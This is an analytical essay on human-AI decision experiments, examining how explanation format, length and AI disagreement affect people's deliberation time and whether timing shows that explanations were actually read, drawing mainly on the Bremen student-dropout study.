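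The position of the highlights is a more likely reason. In the Bremen experiment, the highlights coloured cells in a table that participants had already studied, while in the praise experiment they marked phrases in a response that people were reading for the first time. Participants there had to work out why the AI had picked a phrase and whether it made up for the rest of the response, which may take as long as reading a short text. The red box in the chocolate factory was much easier to judge, because a crack inside it settles the question, whereas a green cell for five passed courses still leaves open whether the student will graduate.

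The workflow affects how much time an explanation can save. In a one-step trial, the explanation can replace some of the work on the case, as the red boxes replaced part of the search. In the two-step workflow, people have already done most of that work when the explanation appears, so it can save less time. This would help explain why all three Bremen formats slowed people down. It cannot be the only reason, because people also slowed down when they judged praise or smartwatch advice in a single step.

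Length also matters, most visibly on the smartwatch, where four short entries added less than half as much time as free text. Text slowed people by similar amounts in the two experiments with clear slowdowns, adding 4.5 to 5.0 seconds to judgements of praise and 4.6 seconds to decisions about smartwatch advice. The Bremen texts, with three paragraphs in the published sample, added about 12 seconds. But a long text only adds time if people read it, and in the main sample of Truss and colleagues, roughly 200 words about a circuit board did not lengthen the median visit.

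## Is the extra time due to the format or to the amount there is to read?

For text explanations, most of the extra time is probably due to the amount there is to read. The Bremen experiment can't show how much of it is, because its formats also differed in content and the team tested them in two separate rounds.

Spillner and colleagues believe that much of the difference in time comes from length and complexity. Reading a text takes longer than looking at a chart or a coloured table. People have to search a bar chart for the facts that interest them, whereas the highlights are in a table they have just used to make their first choice. If they are right, the fourfold time for text applies to the texts in this study, not to text in general. Two short sentences might be as quick to read as highlights, and a chart with thirty bars might take longer than three paragraphs.

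### Two rounds with two different AIs

The first round compared the one-step and two-step workflows, either with highlights or without an explanation. The second used only the two-step workflow and introduced the bar charts and texts.

The AI and the source of the importance values both changed between the rounds. The team wanted an AI that made some mistakes, but even simple models were right about more than 95% of the students, so in the first round they set the suggestions by hand. In the second, they trained a real model and limited its training to keep its accuracy down. They also added two attention tests, one in the final questionnaire and one hidden in an explanation.

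| Comparison | Same round? | What differed besides the format |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights and no explanation | Yes | Nothing else in the design |
| Text and bar chart | Yes | Length and added reasons |
| Text or bar chart and no explanation | No | The AI, the attention tests and the time of recruitment |
| Text or bar chart and highlights | No | All of these, and the source of the importance values |

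The regression cannot separate the effect of the round from the effects of the formats, because everyone who saw a text or a bar chart took part in the second round and everyone else took part in the first.

If something about the second round other than the formats made people 20% slower, the true multipliers would be about 3.3 for text and 2.6 for bar charts, instead of 4.0 and 3.2. The round would have to slow people by a factor of 1.7 to explain the whole gap between highlights and bar charts, and by a factor of 2.1 to explain the gap between highlights and text. Slowdowns that large seem unlikely, especially as the model already adjusts for how quickly people made their first choices.

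The attention test in the questionnaire may have contributed a little to the extra time. The team excluded the 8.7% of participants who failed it, which matches 13 of the 150 people in the second round. The timing analysis also leaves out 13 people, one of the 75 who saw texts and 12 of the 75 who saw bar charts. The test therefore probably removed those 13 people and nobody from the first round. If the 12 people from the bar-chart group were careless and decided twice as fast as the rest, excluding them raised the typical time for bar charts by about 12%. The hidden test matters less because it appeared in only one of the 15 explanations.

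### Reasons that the numbers do not contain

Text and bar charts come from the same round, but the texts contain more than the charts. The published example text, about student 2309, has roughly 270 words and mentions about a dozen facts. One is that the unemployment rate was 8.9 when the student enrolled, which a bar chart would show as a single labeled bar. ChatGPT turned it into a 43-word sentence suggesting that the rate reflects a stable economy, that this may have helped the student find part-time work or an internship, and that such experience improves job prospects. Only the first twelve words state the fact, and the SHAP value supports none of the rest.

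Roughly 100 of the 270 words give reasons or interpretations of this kind. They can lengthen deliberation by adding more to read and by giving people claims to question. The same text later lists a slightly higher GDP as a small disadvantage, so an attentive reader might wonder why a healthy economy helps a student in one paragraph and a larger one hurts him in the next. A bar chart would show two bars pointing in opposite directions, with no theory about the economy to question.

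The comparison between text and bar charts is therefore also a comparison between an explanation with reasons and one without.

### Reading time and deciding time

Deliberation time includes both the time people spend reading the explanation and the time they spend weighing it against their own view. The Bremen log does not separate the two, and people can spend longer reading without reconsidering the decision.

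One way to separate the effects of format and length is to start timing people after they have had a chance to read. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Their 320 participants judged from records whether a school student would pass a class or whether an adult in a census had a high income. A quarter of them saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o without an explanation. The others also saw an explanation by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. For the extreme style, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to use propaganda and logical fallacies, and one of the resulting explanations praised a woman for "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph."

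The three kinds of text had similar average lengths and reading levels. The words appeared one at a time, as in a chatbot. Timing started when the text was complete, which was also when the answer buttons appeared. For people who saw only the prediction, timing started when it appeared.

Response times differed between the four conditions (F(3, 312) = 3.00, p = 0.03), mainly because people were much slower with the extremely persuasive text. If only the number of words mattered, the three texts should have taken about the same time. This suggests that the way a text is written affects how long people think once it appears. They may, for instance, check exaggerated claims against the record.

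Starting the clock only once the full text had appeared did not remove all of the reading from the measured time, so the result does not prove that the format caused the extra time. Words appeared with no pause three-quarters of the time and after a quarter-second pause otherwise, which averages about 960 words a minute. The published neutral text about a student has about 190 words, so it would finish appearing after 12 seconds. A person who reads four words a second would have read about 48 words by then and have about 140 left. The slower times with the extreme version could therefore include more reading or rereading as well as more deciding, perhaps because people wanted to finish the stranger text.

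The neutral version did not clearly slow people down. This fits the idea that an ordinary explanation mostly adds reading time, part of which fell before the clock started. But it would also fit if many participants skipped the text, or if they used the wait to study the record. People who saw only the prediction did not have that extra time.

Marusich and colleagues mainly analyzed accuracy and reliance, and their analysis of time was exploratory. Response times varied a great deal among people who saw the persuasive texts. The researchers compared average times, which a few very slow participants can pull up, although the researchers had removed each person's most extreme trials. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often with the neutral text than with the prediction alone. For explanations in general, much of the increase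 in following the AI came from cases in which it was wrong.

### The same data in different forms

Another approach is to keep the facts constant and change only their presentation. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this for three kinds of chart, in two experiments with 546 people in total. Each chart explained a predicted house price from the same twelve facts about the house. The three were a bar chart, a waterfall plot with a running total, and a force plot. The force plot puts all the contributions in one horizontal strip, with those that raise the price on one side of the prediction and those that lower it on the other.

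Participants answered nine quiz questions about each of two charts, such as whether a certain fact was among the three most important. In the first experiment, they took significantly longer to answer the basic questions with force plots than with bar charts, but the other differences in time were small. People understood bar charts and waterfall plots about equally well and did worse with force plots, mainly when the force plot was the first chart they saw.

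So when reasonable charts show the same facts, they take people about the same time. This is only indirect evidence about the Bremen bar charts, because people have to find a particular bar to answer a quiz question, while someone with AI advice can ignore the chart and click. The quiz times also include reading the question.

People seem to take longer to get information from text than from a chart. In *Accessible Text Descriptions for UpSet Plots*, McNutt, McCracken and colleagues (2025) tested this with a chart that shows how groups overlap, for example how many tennis players have won each combination of the four Grand Slam tournaments. Software generated a text description from the same data, mainly for blind readers. Eighty-three sighted people answered questions about three datasets, one with the chart, one with the text and one with both.

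Participants took an average of 2 minutes 45 seconds with the text alone and 2 minutes 3 seconds with the chart alone (p < 0.01), so the text took about 1.3 times as long. The Bremen ratio of text to bar charts is also about 1.3, but its interval is so wide that the match may be a coincidence. Accuracy was similar in both formats. The researchers had expected the text to be slower because people have to read it line by line, while they can look straight at the relevant part of a chart.

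People did not take significantly longer with both the text and the chart than with the chart alone, although there was much more on the screen. The number of words shown is therefore a poor measure of how much people read. When they can get the answer from a chart, they may use the text only to check that answer, or not at all. The Bremen participants had even less need to read, because they could have answered without any explanation.

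Highlights and bar charts can also leave people with different impressions of the same numbers. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed people sentences in which a redder background meant a word had mattered more to an AI, then asked them to rate the importance of a particular word from 1 to 7. The ratings depended on colour, as they should, but also on word length. In English, they rose with length up to about eight letters, possibly because a longer word has a larger coloured area. The effect of word length disappeared when the researchers showed the scores as bars instead.

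They measured perceived importance and did not compare times between formats. But their results suggest a further reason why highlights might be quick to read. Some participants treated a very pale word as if it had no colour. If the same happened in Bremen, people would have overlooked the faint cells in a student's record and had fewer facts to consider than with a bar chart, where even a short bar has its own row. This is a guess, because the Bremen study did not ask participants which facts they had noticed.

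### How to hold length and content constant

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) show that explanations in two formats can be closely matched in content and length. They gave 240 people diagrams of causes and effects, such as one showing how private tutoring affects test scores through sleep and anxiety. Half of the participants also got a direct explanation, and the other half got a story about a fictional character with a goal. Software produced both versions from the same list of facts and numbers, and their lengths differed by less than 10%. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups in the main analysis, and their ratings of mental effort were almost the same.

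Deng and colleagues tested two ways of writing the same content, but they did not compare completion times because the questionnaire for the direct version had an extra attention question. The Bremen comparison has a similar but larger problem, since both its tests and its AI changed between rounds.

In a separate study, Deng and colleagues watched and interviewed 24 people who could switch freely between the diagram, the direct text and the story. Twenty-two described long passages, repetition or technical terms as a burden. Some searched for keywords, looked for the conclusion first or read only the last paragraph. Doubling the length of a text may therefore not double the time people spend on it, and past a certain length they may even spend less time because they give up.

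To separate format from length and content, an experiment would have to vary them independently. All participants would take part in the same round, with the same AI and the same attention tests. Suppose people take 4 seconds without an explanation and 16 with a text of 270 words that includes reasons. Three altered versions of that text would then show what the additional 12 seconds depend on. The times below are invented, and each column assumes that only one thing matters:

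| Altered version | Only the number of words matters | Only the reasons matter | Only the format matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts and reasons in half as many words | 10 s | 16 s | 16 s |
| Same facts without reasons, in as many words | 16 s | 4 s | 16 s |
| Same words, placed beside the bars of a chart | 16 s | 16 s | Some other time |

The results would probably reflect a mixture of influences, but the pattern would show which is largest. The same test could include highlights with a short reason next to each coloured cell.

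The experiment should also time reading and deciding separately. The explanation could appear without answer buttons, and the participant would press a key when she had finished reading it. This would separate the two imperfectly, because people start to decide while they read. A comparison group could read the same explanations without making a decision, to estimate the reading time alone.

Such a study needn't be very large if each person sees both long and short texts, because each person's times can then be compared with each other. Using the Bremen figure for unexplained variation between decisions, a study in which 100 people each saw eight long and eight short texts could estimate the ratio of time spent on long texts to time spent on short ones to within about 7%. If 50 people saw only long texts and another 50 saw only short ones, with sixteen decisions each, the estimate would be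 accurate only to within about 19%. Both figures assume that length changes everyone's time by the same factor. The order of the texts would also have to be random, because someone who starts with several long ones may have stopped reading by the time a short one appears.

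## Do people take longer when the AI disagrees with them?

In the Bremen experiment, people took nearly twice as long over their final choice when the AI disagreed with their first one. Spillner and colleagues report this as the final choice taking 0.54 times as long when the AI agreed (95% interval 0.48–0.62). The estimate is fairly precise, but the experiment does not show what causes the difference.

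The estimate is more precise than those for the formats, because the AI usually agreed with each person in some cases and disagreed in others, so the model can compare times from the same person. However, the researchers could not assign agreement at random, because it depends on the person's first choice. The cases where people disagreed with the AI may therefore differ from the others in ways that also affect time.

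### A slow first choice predicts a slow final choice

People who took longer over their first choice also tended to take longer over their final one. The coefficient is 0.234, and Spillner and colleagues say that each doubling of the first time adds 26% to the final time. That is right only if they entered the first time as a base-2 logarithm, which rises by 1 with each doubling, so that the final time is multiplied by exp(0.234), or 1.26. With a natural logarithm, which rises by 0.69, a doubling would add about 18%.

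The paper does not state the base of its logarithms. Natural logarithms seem more likely, because they are the default in R, the software the team used. The link between the time spent on the first and final choices is weak in either case. If one first choice takes ten times as long as another, the model predicts a final choice that takes 1.7 times as long with natural logarithms, or 2.2 times with base 2.

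The published coefficients give a prediction in seconds. Suppose someone takes 10 seconds over her first choice and then sees a text explanation from an AI that agrees with her:

```
ln(final time) = 1.397              intercept
               + 0.234 × log(10)    first choice of 10 seconds
               + 1.381              text explanation
               − 0.608              AI agrees
```

With natural logarithms the sum is 2.71, which converts to about 15 seconds. The same steps give the other times in this table:

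| Situation after a 10-second first choice | Natural logarithm | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, AI disagrees | 7 s | 9 s |
| No explanation, AI agrees | 4 s | 5 s |
| Text, AI disagrees | 28 s | 35 s |
| Text, AI agrees | 15 s | 19 s |

These times are predictions calculated from the published table, and they are probably too high. They assume that the team entered the first-choice time without subtracting its average, so the intercept of 4.0 seconds applies to a first choice that took exactly one second. The observed median deliberation time of 5.9 seconds would then imply that a typical first choice took only about a second, too little time to read a student's record. If the team did subtract the average, the 4.0 seconds apply to a typical first choice, and the predictions for text fall to about 16 seconds with disagreement and 9 with agreement. The interactions left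 out of the published table could also explain some of the mismatch between predicted and observed times. The ratio between agreement and disagreement is the same under both assumptions.

The average time people take to decide therefore depends on how often the AI disagrees with them. If a text takes 28 seconds with disagreement and 15 with agreement, the average is about 21 seconds for an AI that disagrees half the time and 18 for one that disagrees a fifth of the time. The rate of disagreement depends on more than the AI's accuracy. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) compared AI systems that made human-like mistakes with systems that made mistakes people usually don't make. It found that the second kind contradicted people's first decisions more often and had slightly more influence overall, partly because people had more opportunities to follow opposing advice.

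### Surprise, difficulty or conflict

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people look for information mainly when the AI surprises them, because they have little reason to find out how it reached a suggestion that confirms what they already think. They based this partly on the fact that most participants failed the attention test, in which the AI agreed with their first choice in every trial.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 377 people looked at 160 photographs of faces and used a slider to give the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then indicated whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and participants could move the slider again. On average, participants who were already confident hardly moved it when the AI agreed with them. After an "over 21" recommendation, the average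 change was close to zero for those who had started above about 62%. Participants moved the slider furthest when the AI contradicted a view they had been very sure of, although they also had the most room to move it in those cases.

The Bremen results fit a moderate version of this idea. People seem to spend some extra time on a text even when the AI agrees with them, but only about half as much as when it disagrees. In the natural-logarithm column, the model gives 15 seconds for text with agreement, because agreement shortens the time by about the same proportion in every format. That is about 11 seconds more than with no explanation, whereas text adds 21 seconds when the AI disagrees. If people ignored the text whenever the AI agreed, text with agreement would take about 4 seconds, the same as no explanation. If they read it equally closely in both cases, it would take 25. Either extreme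 would have produced a very large interaction between agreement and format, and Spillner and colleagues found no notable one.

But people who saw no explanation also took roughly half as long when the AI agreed with them, so interest in the explanation can't be the only cause. These people could only go back to the student's record or think again about their choice.

Another possibility is that hard cases cause both the delay and the disagreement. A person who finds a student's record confusing takes longer over both choices and is also more likely to get the first one wrong, which makes disagreement with a fairly accurate AI more likely. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes an earlier study in which people spent more time on cases where the AI was wrong, and were still less accurate on them. The wrong advice may have slowed them down,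 or those cases may have been difficult for people too.

The Bremen model partly addresses this problem by including first-choice time. For the measured link to explain the whole effect of disagreement, first choices would have to take about 13 times as long when the AI disagrees as when it agrees, or 6 times with base-2 logarithms. The model has already subtracted whatever that link explains. But first-choice time is a crude measure of difficulty, since some people choose quickly because they are sure and others because they have given up. The model therefore probably understates the effect of difficulty, and the 0.54 may still include some of that effect.

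The link between time spent on the first choice and time spent on the AI's advice is ambiguous in the same way. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who are less sure of their first choice spend longer on the AI's suggestion and explanation. Or they may still be thinking about the original problem. Kovach and colleagues found that the time people took over their first estimate did not, by itself, predict whether they would revise it after getting advice.

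Finally, disagreement may take time to resolve even if the case is easy and the explanation adds nothing. People have to work out whether they or the AI are wrong, rather than just submit the same choice again as they can when the AI agrees. In a study of medical emergencies, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), several participants said that a recommendation that contradicted their initial decision had prompted them to reflect on it. Some of the veterinary radiologists Fogliato and colleagues surveyed complained that mistaken AI findings made them look for things they eventually decided were not there.

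*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) offers some experimental support, because the researchers controlled how long people had to decide. When people had 25 seconds instead of 10, their average disagreement with wrong AI predictions rose by 0.15. This suggests people need time to move away from bad advice. But these participants may have started from the AI's answer and adjusted it, whereas the Bremen participants started from their own.

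All three causes probably contribute. People who saw no explanation also took longer when the AI disagreed with them, which is good evidence that disagreement does more than prompt people to read the explanation. But this result doesn't show how much of the extra time comes from the conflict and how much from the difficulty of the task.

### How to separate the causes

The most useful change would be to randomize whether the AI agrees with a person's first choice. Hard cases would then be equally common whether the AI agreed or disagreed, so any remaining difference in time would come from the disagreement itself. But the AI would be right only half the time, which participants might notice.

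Asking people to rate their confidence after their first choice would help separate surprise from conflict. An AI that disagrees surprises someone who is 95% sure much more than someone who is 55% sure, but the less confident person may find it harder to decide between the two answers. Eye tracking could show what people look at during the additional time.

| Test | If surprise makes people look for information | If hard cases are slow anyway | If conflict takes time to resolve |
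|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement assigned at random | Disagreement still takes longer | No difference | Disagreement still takes longer |
| Confidence rating after the first choice | Longest times for confident people whom the AI contradicts | Longest times for unsure people, whether or not the AI agrees | Longest times for unsure people whom the AI contradicts |
| Eye tracking | More time on the explanation after disagreement | More time on the record of a hard case, whether or not the AI agrees | More movement between the record and the advice after disagreement |

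Researchers could also reanalyse the existing Bremen data. In the published model, the coefficient for first-choice time combines differences between slow and fast people with differences between each person's own slow and fast choices. Adding each person's average first-choice time as a separate predictor would separate the two. If the link came mainly from generally slow people, it would be weak evidence about uncertainty in particular cases.

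### Does stating a first choice change how people treat the advice?

The Bremen participants had committed to an answer before the AI disagreed with it. Other experiments suggest that committing first protects people against bad advice, but it is less clear whether it also makes them reject good advice.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) had trainee teachers read classroom scenarios and choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise, while another saw the recommendation first. Half of the recommendations matched the answer of an expert panel, and the other half contained a plausible mistake. With misleading advice, the odds of a fully correct answer were 1.9 times as high for the group that judged first (95% interval 1.4–2.6).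 With good advice, they were 0.82 times as high (0.60–1.13). The difference with good advice is not statistically significant, but the interval is also consistent with a substantial disadvantage from judging first.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) also found that wrong AI advice in a simulated court task reduced accuracy more when people saw it before making their own judgment.

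Yan describes two ways a first answer could affect how people respond to advice, though the experiment measured neither. It gives people something to compare the advice with, which could help them notice a mistake, but it could also make them defend their answer. Comparing the two carefully would make people take longer after a disagreement, whereas people determined to keep their answer might dismiss the advice at once.

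The radiologists in the two-step workflow look more like the second case. They often spent little time on the AI's findings and changed only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's, while the Bremen participants switched in 43% of disagreements. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience, so they had more reason to trust their own judgment than volunteers predicting dropouts. They also had more to check. The published figures imply roughly four conflicts per image, spread over 33 possible findings, which makes it easier to let some conflicts pass.

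Fogliato and colleagues found another hint that commitment reduces attention to the AI. When radiologists saw something that the AI had not flagged, those in the one-step workflow wanted a colleague's opinion in 11% of cases, compared with 6% of cases for those in the two-step workflow. The study had so few radiologists that this difference could easily be due to chance.

People may also ignore late advice because they have already seen the evidence behind it. *First Impressions* (2026) found that people who had read user reviews first often did not change their opinion after seeing an AI summary of them. A summary adds little to reviews that someone has just read, so keeping the same opinion is not necessarily stubborn.

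In the largest of these experiments on the order of judgment and advice, people predicted slightly more accurately when they answered first. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked people to estimate the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, or that borrowers would default. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, people who saw the algorithm's estimate immediately scored 0.774 for defendants and 0.802 for loans. People who made their own estimate first and then updated it scored 0.782 and 0.813.

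Even the first estimates of people in the two-step workflow (0.772 and 0.799) were better than the estimates of people who never saw the algorithm (0.750 and 0.757). Green and Chen conclude that people learned from the algorithm's earlier predictions. A first choice in this workflow is therefore fully independent of the AI only in the first case of the session.

The Bremen estimate could be affected if participants learned to anticipate the AI. Agreement would then have become more common towards the end of the session, when practice had probably also made participants faster. The published list of fixed effects does not include a case's position in the session, so the estimated effect of agreement may include some of the effect of practice. Adjusting for first-choice time would remove part of the practice effect, because practice speeds up first choices too.

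Spillner and colleagues expect people to pay more attention to surprising advice even when nobody asks them for a first choice, since people often form an opinion without stating it. To test this, researchers could show all participants each student's record for the same length of time before the advice appears, but ask only half of them to state a choice. The stated choices would show which students people tend to judge differently from the AI. If the group that stated no choice also slowed down on those students, the effect would not depend on stating a choice.

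## Does the time show that people read the explanation carefully?

Deliberation time can show that someone did not read a whole explanation, but it can't show that they did. In the Bremen experiment, a typical decision with a text took about 11 seconds, while the published sample text takes over a minute to read. So people who took four times as long with a text still usually read only part of it.

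### The instruction that almost nobody obeyed

In the second round of their study, Spillner and colleagues hid an attention test in one of the fifteen explanations. It told participants to choose the wrong answer, against both the student's record and the AI's suggestion. The final questionnaire contained an ordinary attention test, which openly told people it was a test and which answer to pick. Only 8.7% of participants failed the ordinary test, but 87% of those who passed it had failed the hidden one.

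About 18 of 137 people passed both. They almost certainly read the hidden instruction, because people switched away from an AI that agreed with them in only 0.68% of cases across the experiment.

It is harder to say what the other 87% did. The team first thought that almost nobody had taken the tasks seriously. They tried to identify careless participants by their speed, but no unusually fast group stood out, and fast decisions were no less accurate than slow ones.

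The location of the test explains many of the failures. It was in the easiest of the fifteen cases, where every participant's first choice was correct and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to look for more information. People generally took about half as long when the AI agreed with them. Spillner and colleagues also concede that they hid the test too well.

Some people may have read the instruction and ignored it. The study's stated aim was to direct help to students who were likely to drop out, so an instruction to give a wrong answer could have looked like a mistake or a trick. To pass, a participant had to read the instruction, take it seriously and act against her own judgment.

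The result is good evidence that most people don't read every explanation in detail. It provides little evidence about the other fourteen cases, especially those in which the AI contradicted the participant. It provides none about highlights, which were not part of the second round, and the published failure rate combines texts and bar charts.

### How much of a text can people read in 11 seconds?

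Spillner and colleagues also report that people spent less than 5 seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases. This figure probably includes the people who saw no explanation, based on a rough calculation from the overall median of 5.9 seconds and the published multipliers and variances. The calculation assumes that the logged times within each format follow a bell curve.

| Format | Typical decision | Decisions under 5 s |
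|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.7 s | 73% |
| Highlights | 5.0 s | 50% |
| Bar chart | 8.6 s | 29% |
| Text | 10.8 s | 22% |
| All four groups | 5.9 s | 44% |

The estimate for all four groups almost matches the published 44.8%, but for the three groups with explanations it is 34%. The published figure therefore probably overstates how often people rushed past an explanation, and for text explanations the share may be closer to a fifth. The typical times here are shorter than the 4.0 to 15.9 seconds given earlier for the same formats because they include the many cases where the AI agreed.

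Even 11 seconds is far too short for the sample text. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading studies, *How many words do we read per minute?*, puts the average for adults who silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about four words a second. The text about student 2309 has roughly 270 words, so it takes about 68 seconds. Someone who starts at the top and reads at that speed gets this far:

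| Time | Words | Point reached |
|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 26 | The prediction, with academic performance and finances as the main reasons |
| 11 s | 43 | The middle of the first sentence about exams |
| 38 s | 150 | The end of the reasons why the student is likely to graduate |
| 48 s | 192 | The start of the sentence that counts being male against him |
| 68 s | 270 | The end |

A reader who stops after 7 seconds has the gist, which may be enough to decide an easy case. But explanations are also meant to help people notice when an AI decides for discriminatory reasons. This AI counts being male slightly against the student, and someone who reads the text in order only finds that out after 48 seconds. In a bar chart, gender would have its own bar, which people could spot much sooner.

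Unusually fast readers don't change the conclusion. The longest predicted time for a text was 35 seconds, when the AI disagrees. To finish in that time, a person would have to read about 460 words a minute and decide instantly. If everyone had read the whole text at average speed and then taken 4 seconds to decide, the model's baseline without an explanation, the multiplier would have been about 18 instead of 4.

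About 3% of decisions with a text explanation took 68 seconds or more, according to the bell-curve estimate. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the average time in the experiment was further above the median than it would be in a bell curve.

Fifteen texts as long as this one would take 17 minutes to read in full. The other fourteen may have been shorter, but an average reader can read only about 40 words in 11 seconds, and that leaves no time to decide. Readers may also need less time later in the session, because they learn what the texts usually cover and where.

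There is no similar calculation for highlights and bar charts, because people don't read them word by word. A few seconds could be enough to see which cell is the darkest green or which bar is the longest. A 5-second decision is therefore much stronger evidence that someone skipped a text explanation than that they skipped highlights.

### Long times are harder to interpret

A participant who spends 80 seconds on the sample text may have read it once from beginning to end. Or she may have read the first paragraph three times, gone back to the student's record, answered a message in another browser tab, or let her mind wander while her eyes moved along the lines. Some of the Bremen decisions took several minutes, for unknown reasons.

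Similarly, survey researchers may discard responses from people who answered too quickly to have read the questions, but they generally don't treat a slow answer as proof of attention.

Attention checks can also predict reading time poorly. People in Truss and colleagues' two samples failed the checks at similar rates, but only those in one sample spent much longer on the page when text accompanied the chart.

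### Where people look

Eye tracking can separate time spent on an explanation from time spent on the rest of the screen. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers who plan shifts. An AI suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off, and participants accepted or declined each one. Everyone used one version with a short reason under each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and one without reasons.

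When the reasons were shown, people spent a median of 23.7% of their viewing time on the part of the screen with the AI's advice, up from 18.8% without them. The share for the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Both changes were statistically significant.

An explanation can attract a lot of attention without increasing total viewing time. The average times for the three tracked areas (the advice, a list of rule violations and the shift plan) add up to 163 seconds without reasons and 162 seconds with them. With reasons, people spent about 14 seconds longer on the advice and 20 seconds less on the plan. These averages are uncertain because the study had only 16 people, and the team treats only the shift in shares of viewing time as reliable.

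Rollwagen and colleagues think the reasons reassured participants, who then checked the plan less. Participants accepted about the same number of suggestions either way (4.4 out of six without reasons and 4.5 with them), which fits that account. But people may also have checked the plan faster because they knew from the reasons what to look for.

The eye-tracking data don't show whether people read the reasons, because the advice area also contained the suggestions. Three of the 16 participants missed the reasons completely. To measure reading, researchers would need to track the explanation as a separate area, and preferably follow eye movements from word to word.

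Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, measured how long students looked at explanations over repeated use. The students were learning to solve a type of logic problem with software that gave them AI-generated hints. For one group, the first page of an explanation opened automatically with every hint. The first three times, these students mostly looked at it for 5 to 40 seconds. From the fourth to the sixth time, they looked for 0.8 to 5 seconds.

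Boredom may explain part of the drop, but students also had less to read each time because some of the content was the same for every hint. The same could have happened over the fifteen Bremen cases. An average over the whole session would then hide careful reading at the start, and someone who spent little time near the end could already have known how the explanations worked.

Students who viewed the explanations for longer per hint tended to improve more from the first test to the second, with a rank correlation of 0.5. But two students viewed the later explanation pages for 171 and 227 seconds per hint, far longer than anyone else, and both learned very little. One of them did worse on the second test. The correlation probably excludes these two, because the published average for their group is too low to include them. They may have taken so long because they were confused, and timing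 and eye tracking can't distinguish confusion from careful study.

Eye tracking can also make people look more carefully than usual. The hospital staff wore tracking glasses, sat in a room with an interviewer and had to think aloud while they worked. A planner alone at her desk might skip a reason she would feel obliged to read out or comment on in the study. Webcam eye tracking would be less intrusive, but participants would still have to agree to it and would know it was on. Spillner and colleagues raise the same worry about measuring attention to explanations.

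### Comprehension questions and forced waits

Comprehension questions test what people understood from a text. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a website built for this purpose. Participants read three articles in a scrolling window that showed only part of the text at once. After each article, they answered three questions without being able to reread it. The researchers then filtered participants by their score on the nine questions.

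The drawback is that participants know after the first article that more questions will follow, so they will probably read the next two more carefully. Repeated questions in an experiment on AI advice would therefore tend to increase deliberation time. The answers would show how well people can read explanations when they expect a test, but people may read quite differently at work.

Asking a single surprise question after the last case would avoid this problem, but it would give only one answer per person. With 100 people in each format, researchers could estimate the proportion who knew the answer to within about 10 percentage points. The question would have to be about something that appears only in the explanation, since people can remember a student's grades from the record. For student 2309, researchers could ask whether the AI counted his gender for him, against him or not at all.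 People who had not read the explanation would still be right a third of the time if they guessed at random.

Researchers can also lock the answer buttons until an average reader has had time to finish the explanation. At 238 words a minute, that would be 68 seconds for the sample text. But the lock doesn't make anyone read. It also makes deliberation time an unreliable measure, because a fast reader, a slow reader and someone who ignores the text could all answer at 68 seconds.

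Many people would probably look away during such a long wait. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) cites earlier work in which delays of more than 10 seconds made users shift their attention. The wait for the sample text would be almost seven times as long as those 10 seconds.

Marusich and colleagues used a gentler method. They made the words of an explanation appear one at a time to discourage people from skimming or skipping it, but the words appeared too quickly to force anyone to read it all.

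Bahel and colleagues showed a warning when students in the group with automatic explanations tried to close one in less than 27 seconds. The message said why the explanation was worth reading and asked whether they really wanted to close it. The researchers chose 27 seconds because in an earlier study it was the median viewing time of people who enjoy demanding mental work. Ten of the 20 students saw the warning, and seven of them closed the explanation anyway. The other three stayed for another 10, 20 and 28 seconds and opened further pages.

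Four of the seven students who ignored the warning had spent more than 27 seconds on the earlier explanations. Bahel and colleagues conclude that these students probably needed less time and should not have seen the warning. A minimum time based on word count would also be too long whenever an explanation repeats what people have already read.

### When people read something else

A person can also read carefully for several minutes without paying attention to the AI's explanation. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026, *Show me the evidence*) noticed this while preparing an experiment on fact-checking. Participants saw a claim, an AI's verdict on it, how certain the AI was and an explanation. They could also open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on.

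In the first version of the task, participants had unlimited time to decide whether the claim was true. Three people tried it while thinking aloud, and they often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. They could work out the answer from the evidence without the AI. In a log of their times, this long deliberation would have looked like close attention to the AI's advice.

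The team then changed the task so that participants had to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim. Two more people tried this version and paid more attention to the AI. So the question researchers ask can affect what people read, even when the screen stays almost the same.

In the main experiment, 208 people used the new version for eight claims each, and they did not skip the explanations. The two groups that saw full explanations said they had used the explanations in 59% and 61% of decisions, and the documents in 65% and 71%. A third group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the AI's certainty.

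The explanations seem to have replaced some reading of the evidence. In the group without a real explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. In the nurse-scheduling study, people likewise looked less at the shift plan when they were shown written reasons. If someone spends 20 seconds reading an explanation and skips a document that would have taken 20 seconds, their total time stays the same. The extra time measured in an experiment can therefore be less than the time people spend on the explanation.

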